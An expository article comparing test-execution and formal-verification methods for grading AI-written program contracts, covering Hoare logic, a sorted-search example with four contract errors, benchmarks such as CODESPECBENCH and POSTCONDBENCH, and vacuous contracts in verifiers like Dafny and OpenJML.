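# Grading AI-written program specifications: running them on test cases versus formal verification

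## Program contracts and what it means to grade one

A program contract formally states a precondition, which a function's inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which its output must satisfy given those inputs. Programmers have long written contracts by hand, mostly for safety-critical software, so that a mathematical tool can prove that the program satisfies them. Large language models now write contracts too, often together with the program and the proof. Someone then has to check the contract itself, because a program can be proved to satisfy a contract that specifies the wrong behavior. Several research groups have built benchmarks that grade AI-written contracts. Some run the contract on example cases, some use a proof tool to establish something about it for all inputs, and some do both.

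### Preconditions, postconditions and the proof that connects them

C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced a notation for connecting the two clauses to a program. Its modern form is {P}C{Q}, called a Hoare triple, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. It means that if P holds before C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards.

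The words "and C finishes" limit a triple's claim to runs that end. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. Hoare called this condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever, and the triple still holds because the program never finishes.

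A postcondition is an expression that evaluates to true or false. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a function Abs that returns the absolute value of an integer, with the postcondition 0 ≤ y for the result y. Abs satisfies this postcondition, but so does a function that always returns 0.

A deductive verifier turns a program and its contract into logical statements and tries to prove them, usually with an automatic theorem prover. Dafny has one, OpenJML is one for Java, and Verus is one for Rust. *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a page of Verus' official guide, gives the example of a function that multiplies an 8-bit integer by 8. Verus rejects the function at first, because 8 times a large input does not fit in 8 bits. The proof succeeds once a precondition requires the input to be between −16 and 15.

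When Verus checks the body of the function, it may assume the precondition. When it checks code that calls the function, it requires a proof that the argument meets the precondition, and may then assume only the postcondition. In the guide's example, a caller passes 10 and asserts that the result is 80. The assertion is true, but Verus cannot prove it until the function has a postcondition that the output is 8 times the input. Verus also erases all contracts before compilation, so unverified code can call the compiled function with 100 without any check of the precondition.

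A verifier cannot always determine whether a program satisfies its contract. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, count three outcomes for OpenJML: the program satisfies the contract, the program violates it, or the tool cannot determine which, for example because time ran out or because the annotations lack a detail the proof needs. An undecided result is not evidence that the contract is wrong, but a grader still has to record something for it.

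### A search task and four wrong contracts for it

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the ways of getting a contract wrong with a small search task. The input is a sorted array arr of n integers, with n between 1 and 200,000, and an integer k. The output pos is the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur. In plain notation, a right contract for it is:

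```
requires  arr has length n, and 1 <= n <= 200000,
          and arr[i] <= arr[i+1] for every i from 0 to n-2
ensures   either pos = -1, and no element of arr equals k,
          or 0 <= pos < n, and arr[pos] = k,
             and arr[i] != k for every i from 0 to pos-1
```

A clause is too strong if it rules out something the task allows, and too weak if it allows something the task rules out. Each of the two clauses can be wrong in either way, which makes four possible errors. Agarwal and colleagues give a wrong contract for each error, along with a concrete case that exposes it. The text below uses the short names in the table.

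| Error | Wrong clause | Case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | *Distinct values*: each element must be strictly larger than the one before | arr = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 is a legitimate input, and the clause excludes it |
| Precondition too weak | *Length only*: arr must have length n, in any order | arr = [3, 2, 3], k = 2 is not a legitimate input, and the clause admits it |
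| Postcondition too strong | *Found only*: pos must be a position that holds k | arr = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24 has the right answer −1, and the clause rejects it |
| Postcondition too weak | *Any match*: pos is −1 if k is absent, otherwise any position that holds k | arr = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 has the right answer 1, and the clause also accepts 3 |

None of these looks absurd. "Distinct values" uses < where the right precondition uses ≤, and many people would write "any match" if they read the task quickly.

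### Faithfulness

None of the four contracts is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues define faithfulness by comparing two relations, each a set of pairs (x, y). The task's relation contains the pairs in which x is a legitimate input and y is an acceptable output for it. The contract's relation contains the pairs for which P accepts x and Q accepts y given x. The contract is faithful if the two relations are equal.

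Agarwal and colleagues refine equality of pairs by checking the precondition and postcondition separately. This is necessary because a contract can have exactly the right set of pairs and still wrongly admit unsorted arrays, if its postcondition accepts no output for them. No program that finishes on an unsorted array can satisfy such a contract. The working definition is therefore that the precondition must hold for exactly the legitimate inputs and, for each of them, the postcondition must hold for exactly the acceptable outputs. The postcondition's value on illegitimate inputs is irrelevant.

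The definition is exact, but in practice nobody has the full list of pairs that an informal task stands for. The task is a few sentences of prose, which often leave some of the pairs undecided. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, and another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. Both readings have a good postcondition, and only the person who made the request can say which is faithful. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

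Agarwal and colleagues build their benchmark from programming-contest problems, which are an easier case because the contest organisers have already had to settle what counts as a legal input and a right answer. Small gaps remain even in the search task, which bounds n but not k or the elements. A contract that limits k to between minus one billion and one billion may match what the author intended or may be too strong, and the problem statement doesn't give enough information to tell which.

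### What each error does

Hoare's rule of consequence explains why some of these errors are much harder to notice than others. If {P}C{Q} holds, it still holds with a stronger P or a weaker Q. Every program that satisfies the right search contract therefore also satisfies the "distinct values" and "any match" versions. Verifying such a program against either version gives no warning of the error, and programs that the right contract would have rejected can also pass.

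An ordinary binary search satisfies "any match" but is wrong for this task. It looks at the middle of the array and stops as soon as it finds k. On [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20, it returns 2, but the task requires 1. The verifier correctly certifies this program because position 2 does hold a 20.

A precondition that is too strong removes the guarantee for legitimate inputs. If it requires distinct values, the proof covers no array with a repeated element, and on those arrays the program may return nonsense or crash. Less obviously, it can also make part of the postcondition redundant. A strictly increasing array contains k at most once, so the word "leftmost" adds no requirement, and the ordinary binary search passes verification even if the postcondition is perfect.

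Vacuous contracts are the extreme case, with a precondition that admits no input or a postcondition that admits every output. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that any program satisfies such a contract.

The opposite errors tend to be noticeable because the verifier rejects correct programs, but a developer who trusts the contract will look for a bug that doesn't exist. For example, a correct leftmost search that works by halving the array fails verification under the "length only" precondition, which allows unsorted arrays. On [3, 2, 3] with k = 2, it discards the half that contains the 2 and returns −1, so the verifier rejects it even though it does everything the task asked. "Found only" is worse, since no output satisfies it for k = 24 and so no correct program can ever verify.

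Real contracts mix these errors. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) discusses a postcondition that a language model wrote for a function returning the largest prime factor of n, where the programmer assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. The model wrote no precondition. Its postcondition requires that the output divide n and that no number from 2 up to the output's square root divide the output. The postcondition held on all the benchmark's test inputs, but the verifier CrossHair reported a bug in the correct reference program at n = 1, an input the programmer never meant to allow. The postcondition also doesn't require the largest factor, so for n = 12 it accepts 2 as well as 3. It even accepts 1 for every n, because 1 divides n and there are no numbers from 2 up to the square root of 1 to check, so a function that always returns 1 would satisfy it.

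People also overlook weak postconditions. Lahiri describes a model-written contract that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both inputs, and the result to contain no repeats. An empty list always meets both requirements. Changing one "implies" to "if and only if" fixed the contract.

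### Writing a contract from a description or from code

The term "specification generation" covers two different tasks. In the first, the model reads a natural-language description and writes the contract it implies. Richter and Wehrheim's benchmark takes this approach, giving the model the function's signature, documentation and some surrounding context, but not its body. Agarwal and colleagues likewise supply a problem statement and no solution. In the second task, the model reads a program and infers a contract from it. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists the two as separate use cases and describes the second as one where a developer already has code and wants annotations, with a proof that the code matches them.

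Inferring a contract from code carries a risk that the other job lacks. Suppose the code is the ordinary binary search that stops at the first hit. The most accurate contract for that code guarantees only "any match". The proof succeeds because the contract is true of the program, but the bug is now part of the specification. Tools that reason only from the code do this by design. *Specify What?*, a 2024 paper on combining language models with symbolic tools, notes that a purely symbolic generator will produce some odd specification that the buggy program obeys. The inference method in *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) goes further and discards any candidate that excludes something the implementation does within the executions it analyses. If one of those executions contains a bug, the method discards the contract that describes the intended behaviour.

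A language model could do better, because it can often guess what the code was for. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. They planted a subtle bug in each of 50 C programs and asked the model for contracts three times per program. With function names intact, the model noticed the bug in 110 of 150 runs. It recognised what the program was for almost every time, even when the researchers replaced the function names with placeholders.

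Noticing the bug did not help the model much by default. In one program, which checks whether a string is a palindrome, a bug compares the first character with the invisible marker that ends the string. The model spotted this, reasoned that its instructions were to annotate the code as given, and wrote a contract for the faulty behaviour. Granberry and colleagues found such a statement in every reasoning trace they examined. When they changed the prompt to admit that the code might contain bugs and to ask for the intended behaviour, the contracts moved closer to that behaviour. They say in their introduction that the models almost always targeted intended behaviour, but their traces support only the weaker claim that the model could usually see the intent and specified it when told to.

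Ordinary tests show the same tendency. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that the expected results in model-written tests tend to record what the code does, and notes that a test with wrong expectations passes on the faulty code. A benchmark can avoid the problem by using only correct programs, as Le-Cong and colleagues did by checking 700 Java programs by hand against their descriptions. But someone who uses the same model on their own code has no assurance that the code is correct.

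### The conflicting vocabulary

Most of these works grade contracts on whether they are "sound" and "complete", but define these terms differently. Agarwal and colleagues call a clause sound if it accepts nothing that the task rules out, and complete if it accepts everything that the task allows. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of contracts written as Python functions, uses "complete" for rejecting invalid cases, which Agarwal and colleagues call "sound". Wang and colleagues use the same definitions as Agarwal and colleagues for postconditions but swap the two definitions for preconditions.

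Ye and colleagues explain the reason for that last reversal. They treat a contract as the set of programs that satisfy it, and call it sound if it admits only correct programs. A wider precondition requires a program to handle more inputs, so fewer programs qualify. Agarwal and colleagues treat a contract as a set of input-output pairs, and a wider precondition adds pairs. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a function removes the element at index k from an array, where k must be smaller than the array's size. If a model writes that k must be smaller than the size minus one, the precondition wrongly excludes the last element. Ye and colleagues call that precondition unsound, but under Agarwal and colleagues' definitions it is sound and incomplete.

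Le-Cong and colleagues use "consistent" in yet another sense. They call a contract consistent if its statements are true of the given program, regardless of whether they match the task.

| Work | Its first property | What it calls "complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | "Sound": neither clause is too weak | Neither clause is too strong |
| Chen and colleagues | "Correct": neither clause is too strong | Neither clause is too weak |
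| Wang and colleagues; Ye and colleagues | "Sound": precondition not too strong, postcondition not too weak | Precondition not too weak, postcondition not too strong |
| Richter and Wehrheim | "Sound": precondition not too weak, postcondition not too strong | Precondition not too strong, postcondition not too weak |
| Lahiri | "Sound": the contract accepts correct behaviour | The contract rejects incorrect behaviour |
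| Le-Cong and colleagues | "Consistent": the given program satisfies the contract | The contract states every property of the given program |

Readers therefore cannot compare an 80% "soundness" score in one paper with the same score in another. Naming the clause and the direction of the error, as in "precondition too strong", avoids this ambiguity.

### Two families of grader

Nobody has the task's full relation, so every grader needs a substitute, and the choice of substitute largely determines what the grader can detect.

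Execution-based grading uses a finite set of test cases whose correct verdicts are known. Each case is an input or an input-output pair, and it is valid if a faithful contract must accept it and invalid if a faithful contract must reject it. The grader runs the contract as code on each case and compares the result with the known verdict. A precondition can wrongly reject legitimate inputs or accept illegitimate ones, and a postcondition can wrongly reject correct outputs or accept incorrect ones, so catching all four errors requires all four kinds of case.

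Static verification proves a statement for all inputs without running the program. A grader can use it to check whether a program satisfies the generated contract, and a successful proof is called verifier acceptance. The grader can instead use a prover to compare the generated contract, clause by clause, with a reference contract that the benchmark treats as the right answer.

The two families overlap, though Chen and colleagues sort earlier benchmarks into one or the other and put Ye and colleagues' benchmark under static verification. Ye and colleagues' grader first tries to prove that the generated contract matches the reference, then falls back on test cases if the prover reaches no result. Agarwal and colleagues also mix the two, using a verifier to check one concrete case at a time before they run anything.

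Either kind of grader can give a false pass, which is a passing grade for an unfaithful contract, or a false fail, which is a failing grade for a faithful one. Suppose every array in a test suite for the search task contains distinct values. The suite passes the "distinct values" precondition because it holds no array that the clause wrongly excludes. It also passes "any match" because any match in such an array is the leftmost one. Adding one array with a repeated element, together with a wrong answer for it, would prevent both false passes. Verifier acceptance also gives "any match" a false pass, since the proof succeeds for both correct and faulty searches. If the program supplied is the ordinary binary search, acceptance produces a false fail too, because the faithful contract does not verify against it and a grader that uses only the verdict fails the contract because of the program's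 bug.

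## Running specifications on test cases

A grader can run a contract on concrete values once someone has written the contract as code. In Python, the search contract becomes two functions built from assertions, which do nothing when a condition is true and raise an error when it is false:

```
def preconditions(arr, k):
    assert 1 <= len(arr) <= 200000
    assert all(arr[i] <= arr[i+1] for i in range(len(arr) - 1))

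def postconditions(arr, k, pos):
    if pos == -1:
        assert k not in arr
    else:
        assert 0 <= pos < len(arr) and arr[pos] == k
        assert k not in arr[:pos]
```

The grader calls the precondition and postcondition functions on test cases with known correct verdicts. If a call raises an error, the grader counts it as a rejection; otherwise, it counts as an acceptance. For arr = [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the precondition should accept the input, and the postcondition should accept the output 1 and reject the output 3. For arr = [3, 2, 3] and k = 2, the precondition should reject the input.

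Every check has to finish. A condition on every position in an array can be checked with a loop over the array, but a loop over every integer would never end, so the contract's author has to find a finite version of that condition. Running the contract is otherwise easy, but getting enough test cases and labelling them correctly is hard.

### Correct code and faulty variants

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that later benchmarks follow. They gave language models a function's description and asked for a postcondition written as an assertion, but not for preconditions. They called this task nl2postcond.

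Their grader derives its cases from programs. It needs a reference program that is known to be right, a set of test inputs and a set of faulty programs for the same task. A postcondition counts as correct if it accepts the reference program's output on every test input. An assertion that is always true would meet that standard, so Endres and colleagues added a second measure for the postconditions that pass:

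```
bug-completeness = faulty programs with at least one output that the postcondition rejects
                   / all faulty programs in the set
```

Conventional mutation tools make faulty programs by changing an operator or two in a correct one. Endres and colleagues argued that real bugs often differ more from the correct program, so they had GPT-3.5 write the faulty programs instead. For each problem, it wrote 200 ordinary attempts and 200 with a deliberate error. From the programs that failed at least one test, they kept one for each distinct set of failed tests. This left 4 to 233 faulty programs per problem, with a median of 55. The ordinary mistakes were harder to catch with postconditions than the deliberate ones.

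Asking for a more complete postcondition makes the result less likely to be correct, but the correct ones reject more faulty programs. On 164 short Python problems, when the prompt asked GPT-4 for a postcondition covering the whole function, 63% of its attempts were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52%. Many of the simpler postconditions were weak. Of 900 postconditions that Endres and colleagues labelled by hand, 47% contained a type check, such as requiring an integer result, and postconditions of this kind caught 27% of the faulty programs. They also tried the method on 525 historical bugs in Java projects, and for 64 of them at least one generated postcondition distinguished the buggy version from the fixed one.

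Bug-completeness gives credit per program, which hides some weak clauses. Suppose a faulty search of the array above returns 2 for k = 20 and 0 for k = 24, which is not in the array. Both outputs are wrong. The "any match" postcondition accepts the first but still gets full credit for catching the program because it rejects the second.

### 218 cases per problem

Chen and colleagues avoid this by making each wrong output a separate case. CODESPECBENCH has a function-level part and a part built on large code repositories. The function-level part has 2,494 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews by submitting solutions to an automatic judge. The problems were collected in *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A model sees only the problem description and writes the two Python functions. Each problem has four sets of cases, with 217.8 cases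 in total on average.

| Cases per problem | Where they come from | Error they can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 50 valid inputs | Model-written inputs that the judge accepts | Precondition too strong |
| 50 invalid inputs | Model-written inputs that the judge refuses | Precondition too weak |
| 50 right outputs | The judge's output for each valid input | Postcondition too strong |
| 67.8 wrong outputs, on average | Outputs of failed model solutions | Postcondition too weak |

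Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max write the inputs and told them to mix legal and illegal ones. To get wrong outputs, they asked three other models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini) for correct solutions, ran these solutions on the 50 valid inputs, and kept every output that differed from the judge's. So the wrong outputs are mistakes that models actually make. But if every sampled solution to an easy problem is right, this procedure yields no wrong outputs for that problem, and a postcondition that accepts everything would pass. Chen and colleagues report the average number of wrong outputs but no minimum.

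A contract passes only if it gives the right result on every test case. For some of the 15 models tested, the table gives the percentage of problems on which the model met each standard.

| Model | Accepts every valid case | Rejects every invalid case | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 52.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.6 | 51.6 | 42.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 |
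| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 52.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.9 | 34.7 | 25.8 |

All of the models do better on valid cases than on invalid ones, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to write contracts that are too loose. The models date from 2025, so this pattern is more informative than their exact scores.

The all-or-nothing rule strongly affects these results. Counted case by case, Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost no gap, since its contracts accept 94.8% of valid cases and reject 94.3% of invalid ones on average. But the two kinds of error are spread differently across contracts. About 12% of its contracts are too strong, meaning they reject some valid case, and simple division shows that these reject about 44% of their valid cases on average. About 47% are too weak, meaning they accept some invalid case, but these accept only about 12% of their invalid cases on average.

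The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5-mini comes first under the strict rule and sixth under a graded score that combines the two case-by-case percentages, where Gemini 2.5 Pro leads.

### Types and ranges

Chen and colleagues sorted the failed cases of two models by cause. Errors about the type of an input made up 24.9% of the failures for GPT-5-mini and 31.8% for GPT-OSS-120B, and errors about numeric ranges made up another 23.3% and 22.5%. The two kinds of error together account for about half of each model's failures, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models have more trouble stating which inputs are legal than reasoning about algorithms.

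Part of this comes from Python, where a function accepts values of any type even if its parameters are annotated, so a precondition has to check types explicitly. The search contract at the start of this section doesn't check them. It accepts arr = ["a", "b"] with k = "a", because Python compares strings alphabetically and these two are in order. Chen and colleagues give a pair of strings as an example of an input that the judge rejects, and accepting even one such input would make the whole contract fail. In Dafny or Rust, the function's signature would declare an array of integers, and the compiler would reject the call before the contract was checked.

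A bound such as n ≤ 200,000 needs a clause in almost any language, typed or not. The exceptions are the few limits built into types, such as the range of an 8-bit integer. Moving to a typed language should therefore remove most of the type errors but leave most of the range errors, or roughly half of that half.

This estimate is rough because the percentages count failed cases, and one missing type check can fail many cases in the same contract. It is also unclear which errors the breakdown includes. Contracts produce messages like the samples for the type and range categories when they reject a case, for example because an element must be an integer but is a string. A contract that wrongly accepts a case produces no message, yet wrong acceptances affect more than twice as many of GPT-5-mini's contracts as wrong rejections do. If the breakdown relies on such messages, many of the type errors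 are checks that are too strict rather than missing, though declared types would make either kind of check unnecessary.

The need to screen inputs also complicates Chen and colleagues' comparison of contract writing with ordinary coding. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, wrote a working solution for 71.2% of the problems and a passing contract for 13.1% (17.6% in their main results). They infer that good coding does not imply a deep understanding of what the program should do. But the contracts had to do more than the solutions, because they also had to reject malformed inputs, while the solutions only had to handle legal ones.

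### Right answers labelled wrong

An output can differ from the judge's and still be correct. Chen and colleagues introduce their benchmark with the two-sum problem: given a list nums and a number target, return the indices of two distinct elements that add up to target, where exactly one such pair exists. For nums = [3, 2, 4] and target = 6, the judge's output is [1, 2], since 2 + 4 = 6.

If one of the sampled solutions returns [2, 1], the procedure as described treats that output as an invalid case because it differs from [1, 2]. But both outputs name the same two elements, and the problem description in the paper does not fix an order. The contract shown in the paper requires two different indices within the list whose elements add up to target, so it correctly accepts [2, 1] and fails the benchmark as a result. A contract that also required the smaller index to come first would be too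 strong, but it would pass.

Chen and colleagues describe no filter for tasks with several right answers, and their list of limitations doesn't mention such tasks. In an appendix on quality control, they say that they kept only inputs with deterministic outcomes and removed duplicates. Requiring determinism doesn't exclude these tasks, because a judge that returns [1, 2] every time is deterministic even if other answers are also right. Xia and colleagues don't describe such a filter for the source collection either. They leave out problems with "multiple solution entry points", but those are problems that ask for more than one function.

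The effect on the scores depends on how many LeetCode problems allow several answers, and on how often a sampled solution gives a different one. Figures from programming contests suggest that such problems are common enough to matter, though LeetCode may well have a smaller share. *CodeElo* (2025), a contest programming benchmark, found that 30 of 100 randomly chosen problems needed a "special judge", a program that decides whether an output is right instead of comparing it with a stored answer. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports 6 of 39 for problems from the USA Computing Olympiad.

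Mislabelled cases of this kind make faithful postconditions look too weak, which is the pattern in the results. Some of the gap between valid and invalid cases may therefore come from the labels, and the paper doesn't show how much. The labels may also affect the breakdown by topic. GPT-5-mini's postconditions pass for about 66% of problems tagged with sorting methods such as merge sort, but for only 22.2% of those about binary search trees. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of recursive structure, which is plausible, but tree tasks can also have several right answers. For instance, a balanced search tree for the numbers 1 and 2 can have either number at the root.

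Other benchmarks handle this problem differently. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) excludes every problem that needs a special judge. *CodeContests+* (2025) has a language model look for hints in the problem statement, such as permission to print any valid solution, and write a checking program where one is needed. *ScaleBox* (2026) first compares outputs exactly and runs a special judge only when they differ. This method would suit CODESPECBENCH because it would re-examine the outputs that the benchmark now counts as wrong. However, a special judge takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable, which makes it an executable postcondition. To label the cases properly, someone would have to write much of the contract that the model is supposed to produce.

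### Labels from a reference contract

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, accept that drawback. They adapted 40 tasks from a well-known set of Python exercises, changing the wording and usually the task itself so that models could not rely on memorized answers. They wrote a reference postcondition for every task and a reference precondition for the 19 tasks that restrict their inputs. A generated clause passes if it gives the same result as the reference on every test case.

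Prasetya and colleagues also use the reference postcondition to label the cases, which solves the two-sum problem. Like others, they run mutants of the correct program to get wrong outputs, but they count an output as wrong only if the reference postcondition rejects it. If a mutant returned [2, 1], that output would become another valid case.

Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models, with ten attempts per clause. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got a clause right in 78% of attempts on average, and the best open models in 47%. These figures are for single clauses, but a specification passes CODESPECBENCH only if both clauses are right, so the results are not directly comparable. No model got the postcondition right for one task, which was to find the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. The best attempts passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits.

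A reference contract reflects its author's interpretation of the task. In one task, a simple cipher replaces each run of spaces with a single dash. An automatically generated test contained a vertical tab, an obsolete layout character that Python treats as white space. Under the reference contract, a vertical tab is not a space and should stay unchanged. Some of Claude 3.7's postconditions treated it as a space and failed only on that test. Prasetya and colleagues concede that the description was arguably ambiguous, so these may well be false fails.

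### Postconditions for real projects

The tasks described so far are short exercises. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) instead uses 210 Python and 210 Java methods from 121 open-source projects, with test cases taken from each project's own tests. To grade a set of postconditions for one method, Zhang and Zhai insert the set into the method and run the tests. The set is correct if nothing fails, and complete if it also rejects every mutant of the method. Each method has about 24 mutants on average. The benchmark doesn't cover preconditions.

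A mutant must fail the project's tests, which shows that it does something the developers ruled out, and a correct reference set of postconditions must also reject it. GPT-5-mini drafted the reference sets, and two experts repaired the drafts that missed a mutant. The grader never compares a model's answer with the reference set. Requiring both conditions protects against bad labels better than a bare comparison of outputs does, but not completely, because the project's tests and the reference set can both allow only one of several acceptable results.

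Average scores were low across five models and three kinds of input (code, comments or both). GPT-5's sets were correct in 48.3% of attempts and complete in 25.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were correct more often (62.9%) but complete less often (20.7%). When the models saw only the comments and signatures, the setting closest to writing a contract from a description, completeness fell to 17.7% for GPT-5 and 15.0% for Claude. Because a complete set must also be correct, the completeness percentages correspond to the pass rate in CODESPECBENCH, not to its middle column.

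Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 incorrect sets of specifications and found that 54% of the failures came from misusing the specification language. A common mistake in Java was to refer to the earlier value of a variable that did not exist before the method ran. A short grammar guide in the prompt raised Claude's correctness from 62.9% to 81.4% but its completeness only from 20.7% to 28.3%, so syntax accounted for much of the problem with correctness but little of the problem with completeness.

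Among sets that were correct but incomplete, 78% of the sampled misses came from weak constraints on the return value. For a method that computes the distance between two points, Claude's set required the result to be a non-negative decimal number, and to be zero exactly when the points coincide. A mutant that starts its sum of squares at 1 whenever the points differ meets these conditions but returns the wrong distance for every such pair. GPT-5's set recomputed the distance and caught the mutant.

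The completeness score depends on which mutants the benchmark includes. Some are made by small mechanical edits, such as changing a comparison, and others by having a language model rewrite single lines. Without the model-written mutants, Claude's completeness would have been 29.4% instead of 20.7%. Randomly dropping half of them changed the scores very little, so the variety of faults seems to matter more than their number.

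The selection of methods probably inflates the scores somewhat. The experts removed 87 of 297 sampled Python methods and 24 of 234 Java methods, mostly because the specification tools could not express what was needed, such as for concurrent code. Every remaining method has a set of postconditions that can pass.

### One failure and a clean run

A single failed case can prove that a contract is unfaithful. For example, if the "any match" postcondition accepts position 3 for k = 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], that case is enough to prove it unfaithful, and it also shows which clause is faulty and the direction of the error. The proof depends on the case being labeled correctly. If the label comes from an exact comparison with one stored output, someone should check that the task has no other right answer before concluding that the contract is wrong.

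Passing every test proves only that the contract agrees with the labels on the cases in the suite. Benchmarks often support their suites with coverage figures, which give the share of a program's code that the tests execute. CODESPECBENCH reports 96.3% of statements and 93.6% of branches. But a contract can have errors that don't correspond to any line of the program. For example, tests on arrays of distinct values can execute every line and branch of a binary search for the leftmost match, but they can't expose a contract that wrongly accepts any match, since the leftmost match is then the only one.

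Prasetya and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their handwritten tests covered every branch of the correct programs. When they added automatically generated tests, 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that had passed the handwritten tests failed. More inputs clearly help. Endres and colleagues had about 775 tests per problem, and when they checked 900 postconditions by hand, they found that the tests had wrongly certified only 1.1% as correct. With the much smaller original test suite for the same problems, 7% of GPT-4's successes would have been false. Both figures concern postconditions that reject some right output. They don't cover wrong outputs that no faulty program in the set produced.

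Test cases also miss some errors for practical reasons. A precondition for the search task that omits the limit of 200,000 elements is too weak, but only an array with more than 200,000 elements can reveal the error. Chen and colleagues told the models that wrote their test inputs to avoid excessively large arrays, so a contract with this kind of gap is likely to pass every case.

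## Proving that the program meets its generated contract

Many evaluations of AI-written contracts give a deductive verifier a program and the contract that a model wrote for it, and count the contract as a success if the verifier accepts it. The verifier never runs the program, so an array with more than 200,000 elements, which is awkward to put in a test suite, makes no extra work for it.

### What acceptance covers

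A verifier checks whether any legal input would make an assertion false, as OpenJML's documentation describes it. A legal input is one that the precondition allows, and the assertions include the postcondition and some built-in checks, such as that array indices stay in bounds. If the prover shows that no such counterexample exists, the verifier accepts the program. OpenJML's *JML Tutorial* (JML, the Java Modeling Language, is the notation for these contracts) compares this to executing the method symbolically for every legal input, and calls the result a more powerful statement of correctness than testing gives. The proof relies on the contracts of any other methods that the program calls, so it holds only once those methods verify too.

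A successful proof fully covers one of the four kinds of test case in the previous section. If the program is correct, the proof shows that the postcondition accepts the program's output for every input that the precondition admits. But the proof does not check whether the postcondition rejects wrong outputs, and the generated precondition itself determines which inputs the proof covers.

Even this one check catches real errors. In an example from Le-Cong and colleagues, a method computes the greatest common divisor of an array, but the model's postcondition requires the result to be the array's smallest element. OpenJML rejected the contract. No proof could exist, because the greatest common divisor of [4, 6] is 2, which isn't in the array. The contract would have passed a test suite made of arrays like [2, 4, 6], where the smallest element is also the greatest common divisor.

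Another of their examples adds 2 to a number num, t times, and its postcondition is that the result equals num + 2 × t. This fails if the sum exceeds the largest Java integer, about 2.1 billion, so the contract also needs a precondition that keeps the sum in range. Tests with ordinary numbers would never reveal that the precondition was missing. OpenJML can report the possible overflow, and Le-Cong and colleagues found that such range errors were among the most common reasons for rejection.

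The proof depends only on the program, the contract and any annotations that help the prover, so it does not compare the contract with the task. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes an example from IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to process each request exactly once, although the code did so. When researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, the broken version still verified.

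### Contracts that every program satisfies

The search for a counterexample also explains why verifiers accept vacuous contracts. If the postcondition is `ensures true`, no input can make it false. If the precondition requires a character to come both before 'A' and after 'z', there are no legal inputs to search. In both cases the verifier finds no counterexample, whatever the program does.

The contradiction can be less obvious. OpenJML's documentation gives an example of a method that returns its argument i. The precondition requires i to be negative, the postcondition requires the result to be positive, and a statement inside the method tells the verifier to assume that i is positive. No number is both negative and positive, so the verifier has no cases left to check and verification succeeds. OpenJML has a feasibility check that reports this problem, but it is off by default because it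 can be slow. The check also passes if even one input satisfies the conditions. A contract that requires both i ≤ 0 and i ≥ 0 passes because zero meets both, even if the programmer meant to allow many more values.

A contradiction in one function's contract can also make the proof of another function meaningless. A page on proof dependencies from Dafny (2023) describes a search function, not yet implemented, whose postcondition requires the result to lie strictly between two given positions. When a caller passes positions 0 and 1, no whole number lies between them, and from this postcondition Dafny can prove any statement about the result, including false ones.

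Dafny can warn when a proof rests on a contradiction or on unreachable code. It tracks which parts of the program the prover used and checks whether the proof ever used the statement it was supposed to prove. The tracking adds about 30% to verification time. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes the method in detail, along with an older "smoke test" that several verifiers offer. The smoke test inserts the assertion `false` at various points and checks whether the verifier can prove it. Tracking can also find code that a contract leaves unconstrained. For a binary search with no postcondition, Dafny proves only that the program has no runtime errors such as an index out of bounds. The proof doesn't use the return statements, so the function could return any number and still verify.

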